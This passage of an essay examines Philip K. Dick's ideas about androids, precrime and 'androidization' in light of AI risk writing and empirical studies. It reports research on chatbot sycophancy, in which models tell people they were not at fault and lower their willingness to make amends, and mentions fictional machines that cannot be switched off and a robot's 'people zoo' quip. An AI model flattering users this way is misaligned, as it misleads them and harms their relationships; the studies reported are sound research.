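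The word "precrime" implies Dick's objection that the state is acting against people for things they have not done. It fits the British project imperfectly, because the project is still research and detains nobody. Dick's seers also foresee a particular murder, while software can only estimate a probability from records of other people, so detaining someone because of a score would be even harder to defend than detention in the story.

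### Catastrophic risk and the Philip K. Dick robot

Writing about AI catastrophe rarely mentions Dick. When Schwitzgebel discusses the subject, he turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine that makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it converts everything people love into them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots, a list that does not include Dick.

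The plot of Dick's best-known novel probably explains some of this. Its androids are a handful of fugitives, and two bounty hunters kill them all in about a day. Some of his short stories are much closer to current fears. In "Second Variety" (1953), self-replicating weapons learn to imitate people and turn on both sides in a war. In "Autofac" (1955), automated factories go on consuming scarce resources after the war they were built for, and the survivors cannot switch them off. These factories are quite close to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which he described half a century later.

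Dick's name also appears in articles about robot takeovers because of a robot built to look like him. The roboticist David Hanson and his collaborators showed it at the NextFest exhibition in 2005. IEET's *Genius Machines* says the robot's conversation software drew on thousands of pages of Dick's writings, including journals and letters. The first head went missing on a flight, and Hanson's company later built another.

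In a 2011 programme in the American science series *NOVA*, a reporter asked the Philip K. Dick robot whether machines would take over the world. It replied that the reporter was its friend and that even if it evolved into Terminator, it would be nice to him. Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will "Keep You Warm and Safe"* and The Daily Dot's *Sci-fi author's robotic clone plans to keep humans in a 'people zoo'* both quote its next line, "I'll keep you warm and safe in my people zoo". Emerj, a technology site, combined that line with Dick's title *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* in the headline "Screw electric sheep, androids dream of people zoos".

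The Daily Dot's word "plans" implies that the robot had an intention, but a funny line in an interview isn't evidence of one. Emerj thought the answer sounded scripted. Dick can't have written all of it, because it mentions *The Terminator*, which came out two years after he died.

### Is fiction evidence?

Yudkowsky objects that stories are poor evidence about the future. Authors invent and select events to make a story work, so their books and films are not a representative sample of what might happen. A thousand films about rebellious robots would not make a rebellion more likely. The objection applies equally to reassuring stories. One reader of The Posthumanist's essay argued that benign machines outnumber hostile ones on screen, but that count reflects the tastes of screenwriters and audiences.

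The political scientist Isabella Hermann argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that storytellers make AI human-like because drama needs characters. She reads these machines as metaphors for human and political concerns. She argues that people who take them literally worry about conscious robots and overlook how governments and companies already use AI to score, manipulate and watch people.

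Defenders of science fiction can reply that an author may use a story to pose a question without proving an answer. Philosophers also invent cases, such as Schwitzgebel's robot with a 15 per cent chance of being a person. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that wide reading in science fiction, with its simulated people and sentient spaceships, helps to show that a being's thoughts, feelings and relationships matter morally and its material does not. If an author stipulates that a spaceship feels pain, readers can judge how its crew ought to treat it without needing a representative sample of cases. However, Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that moral intuitions formed in a world without AI may be unreliable about very strange minds.

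This reply works for moral principles but not for facts about actual machines. *Blade Runner* can persuade someone that it would be wrong to enslave a being like Batty, but it can't show that any chatbot is such a being, which is the step The Posthumanist takes. The reply also doesn't answer Hermann's point about what people overlook. Her complaint fits the android headlines better than "precrime", which Dick invented for a story about a government that judges people by prediction.

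## Are people becoming more like machines, as Dick warned?

In the 1970s Dick explained how a person could turn into an android. People who write about chatbots have since repeated his warning, often simplifying it.

### How a person becomes an android

Dick set out the idea in a speech to a science fiction convention in Vancouver in 1972. The local newspaper covered the speech in February, although a bookseller's catalogue dates it to March. Walsh (1972) announced in *Science-fiction...comes of age* on Friday 18 February that Dick would speak the next evening, and quoted from the speech the following Monday in *Canada Gains A Noted Science Fiction Writer*.

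In *The Android and The Human*, Dick (1972) argues that a person becomes an android by becoming a means to somebody else's end. Some people allow this to happen, and others are manipulated without knowing it. Dick thought governments had developed systematic ways of using people like this, and he objected even when the end was good. "Androidization requires obedience," he said. "And, most of all, predictability." In his view, the authorities want people to respond as reliably as a torch that lights every time.

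Dick suspected that the essence of the android mind was an inability to make exceptions. His example was a pigeon trained to inspect parts on an assembly line. It pecked a button to reject each faulty part and received a grain of corn. It could work for eighteen hours, and it kept rejecting faulty parts after the corn ran out. Dick said that in the pigeon's place he would have cheated and rejected a good part whenever he was hungry, while an android would starve rather than cheat.

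Dick saw the remedy in unruly teenagers. He preferred a boy who smuggles four friends into a drive-in cinema in the boot of his car to a protester who sits down in front of a troop train, because organised protest only sets one force against another. He also admired the "phone freaks", who built devices to make free calls. He ended with the story of a girl who filled her car with cases of Coca-Cola from a parked truck, drank it with her friends for weeks, and returned the empty bottles for the deposit.

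These teenagers are disobedient, but nothing in the stories shows that they are kind. Three years later, in *Man, Android and Machine*, Dick (1975) gave more weight to kindness. He wrote that a human without empathy is the same as an android built without it, because both watch what happens to others and do nothing. He also wrote that a machine that interrupts its work to help someone is acting as a human should. Dick mentioned the robot taxis in his fiction, and *Have you corrected your racist robot?* (Ahmari, 2026) retells the best-known scene with one, from *Now Wait for Last Year* (1966). A surgeon asks a taxi whether he should leave his wife, who has incurable brain damage and has treated him badly. The taxi says that it would stay with her, and he stays.

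Both accounts involve exceptions to a routine. The pigeon can't break its routine even to feed itself, while the helpful machine breaks its routine for somebody else. But predictability and indifference are different faults. A nurse who turns up for every shift is predictable but may be very caring, and a swindler can be unpredictable and still not care about his victims.

### Meeting halfway

Dick expected people to become more like machines while machines became more like people. In the 1972 speech he said that people and computers "may meet each other halfway", and imagined a man called Fred White shooting a robot, which weeps and bleeds. The dying robot shoots back and sees smoke rise from the electric pump it had taken for White's heart. The 1975 essay also describes living beings turning into things while mechanical ones come alive. Dick is often summarized as worrying about people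 and not about machines. Orange Pill Wiki's *The Android Mind*, for example, describes him as less concerned with robots becoming like humans than with humans becoming like robots.

Dick did not think this gave machines minds like ours. He told the Vancouver audience that machines lack intent in the human sense. People build a pistol to fire a bullet, but the pistol doesn't want to fire. He then weakened the contrast with an idea from the philosopher Spinoza. A falling stone that could think would believe it wanted to fall, and people may be just as wrong about their own choices. Elsewhere in the speech he called artificial constructs "in many deep ways, actually human already", so he was not entirely consistent. His warning can still hold if machines aren't conscious, as long as people behave more rigidly, or care less, than they used to.

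Dick (1978) added another cause in a later speech, *How to Build a Universe That Doesn't Fall Apart Two Days Later*. He said that governments, corporations and the media manufacture false realities, and that "Fake realities will create fake humans", who then sell more false realities to other people. He was thinking mostly of television. He thought police shows, in which the police always win, taught viewers to be passive and cooperate.

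Both speeches are more hopeful than the warning people usually take from them. In 1972 Dick trusted teenagers not to listen. In 1978 he said that children watch television and reject what is false, and that an authentic human being will refuse to do what he knows he shouldn't, whatever the consequences.

### Who repeats the warning

The political scientist Henry Farrell discussed the 1978 speech in "Philip K. Dick and the Fake Humans" (*Boston Review*, January 2018), which he later reprinted in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, as *The PKD Dystopia*. Most of the fake humans in the essay are software, such as the tens of thousands of "fembots" that sent chatty messages to men on the dating site Ashley Madison, and the bots that, by one estimate, produced about a fifth of the measurable political discussion around the 2016 American election. Farrell thinks people change in such a world,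 but he mainly fears that they will no longer know whom to believe. That would make them suspicious, which is almost the opposite of obedient. He quotes Dick's passage about fake humans but leaves out the hopeful ending.

Farrell and Wang's (2026) *Financial Times* essay, *Does Silicon Valley dream of Philip K Dick?*, comes closer to androidization. They note that the bounty hunters in Dick's novel grow to resemble the androids they kill for money. They also report that Meta has asked its employees to train their own AI replacements by letting it record all their clicks. This clearly treats people as a means. The employees have so far been unenthusiastic, a response Dick would have liked. Farrell and Wang don't want people to give up on technology, and they point out that some of Dick's machines side with humanity.

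Ahmari applies the idea to office work. He met an editor, whom he calls Laura, who used to translate product descriptions for an online shop and now corrects an AI's translations. Because she checks the machine's output against a list of sensitivities, he asks which of them is the android. But his own account of her job weakens the comparison. Laura noticed that a literal description of a figurine, a wife threatening her drunken husband with a rolling pin, might sound "kinky" to foreign customers. Her employer still needs her because the AI can't make that kind of judgement. Her work would fit Dick's description better if she had to approve whatever the machine wrote.

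Zorina Khan, an economist at Bowdoin College, also starts from Dick's androids but reaches a different conclusion. In *The Inverse Turing Test*, Khan (2025) describes the empathy test and then suggests that AI may embody admirable human qualities, such as balance and objectivity. A line in the article about humans adopting "AI-style phrasing" resembles Dick's warning, but ChatGPT wrote it during a conversation with her, so it isn't evidence that people talk that way.

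Other writers make similar arguments without relying on Dick. The psychologist Sherry Turkle, author of *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s. In the interview *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), she says that a chatbot can only pretend to have empathy, but that for many people the pretence becomes "empathy enough". Because the chatbot always approves of them, they begin to find fault with friends and relatives who sometimes don't. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant manage their diary, then write their emails, and ends up as a "passive approver" of its plans. This is very close to Dick's point about obedience.

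*LLMorphism* (2026) names the habit of seeing oneself as a language model and distinguishes it from dehumanization, which usually means denying that other people are fully human. In 1972 Dick quoted a man who described himself in a similar way, saying that he received signals from others but couldn't generate any of his own until an injection recharged him. Dick concluded that the man's soul was dead or had never lived. He concluded this too quickly, because someone can describe himself as a machine and still treat other people well.

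Portella argues that people have always lived through their tools, so there was never a purely natural human being for machines to corrupt. But he shares part of Dick's fear. He expects AI that predicts likely words and choices to narrow what people create. Borrowing a phrase from the media theorist Paula Cardoso, he calls this a reduction of the possible to the probable.

### Are people's words becoming more alike?

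Portella's prediction can be tested. If AI makes people more predictable, people who use it should produce more similar work than people who don't.

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, so each writer had a reason to accept the help. But the stories by writers who could get one idea were 10.7 per cent more similar to one another than those by people working alone. The researchers could see this loss of variety only by comparing the stories.

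Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) obtained a more mixed result in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* People wrote argumentative essays alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were less varied than those written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of variety. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the words people wrote themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone.

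Speech is harder to explain this way, because nobody inserts a chatbot's words into a live conversation. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and podcasts. They found that speakers' use of words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Picking up a fashionable word is also a small change, and people do the same after reading a newspaper or moving to a new city.

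These studies measure how far people resemble one another, whereas Dick feared that someone in power could predict how a given person would respond to an order. People who all say "delve" could still refuse to do as they were told. Formulaic writing is also older than chatbots. The text that most detectors in the Voight-Kampff contest wrongly flagged as machine-written included an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. A better test of androidization would record how often people follow an AI's advice when they have good reason to think it is wrong, and whether they do so more often after months of using the AI.

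### Are people caring less?

The most direct evidence on indifference comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common it is by giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault 51 per cent of the time.

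Two experiments then tested the effects of flattery. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read an AI's reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict against that person. Those who read the flattering reply were 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Flattery lowered their willingness to make amends by 10 per cent, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, and made them surer that they had been right.

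The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel, and that person's point of view, less often. This may explain the result, and it resembles what Dick meant by indifference. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they apologised. They also compared the flattering chatbot with a franker one, without a control group that used no chatbot. The difference could arise partly because the franker chatbot made people more willing to apologise, in which case AI can encourage concern for others as well as weaken it.

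In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or, as a control, to play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships overall, though those who saw it as more human-like reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. The study doesn't show what years of heavy use might do, but the result counts against any general claim that talking to a machine makes people colder.

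It is also unclear which habits would do the harm. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports Guingrich and Graziano's argument that how people treat an AI they perceive as conscious tends to affect how they treat one another. If so, bullying a chatbot could be worse practice for dealing with people than befriending one. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* describes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who keeps his doubts about his chatbot's consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. Gleick regards this as a delusion, though it isn't indifference. Dick began his 1972 speech with the opposite danger, that someone who learns to see the world around him as dead may come to see his friends as stones too.

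Research on robots offers little evidence so far on whether people are becoming more like machines. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which examines robots that adapt to their users, warns that these robots may reduce a person to a profile to be optimised, but acknowledges that direct evidence of this is limited.

### The same complaint about every medium

People have made similar complaints about earlier media. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Dick admitted to his Vancouver audience that he had made a similar mistake. He and other science fiction writers had expected mass communications to reduce everyone to "mediocrity and uniformity". Instead, he said, young people had heard so much persuasion that they stopped listening. He described a boy who disconnects his car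 radio in the middle of a government speech about Vietnam because he wants to fit better speakers.

That record is a good reason to doubt confident predictions about chatbots, but a radio broadcasts the same speech to everyone, while a chatbot answers each user individually, often with approval. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. Dick's teenagers escaped the official message because it bored them, but people have much less reason to stop using a chatbot that tells them they are right.
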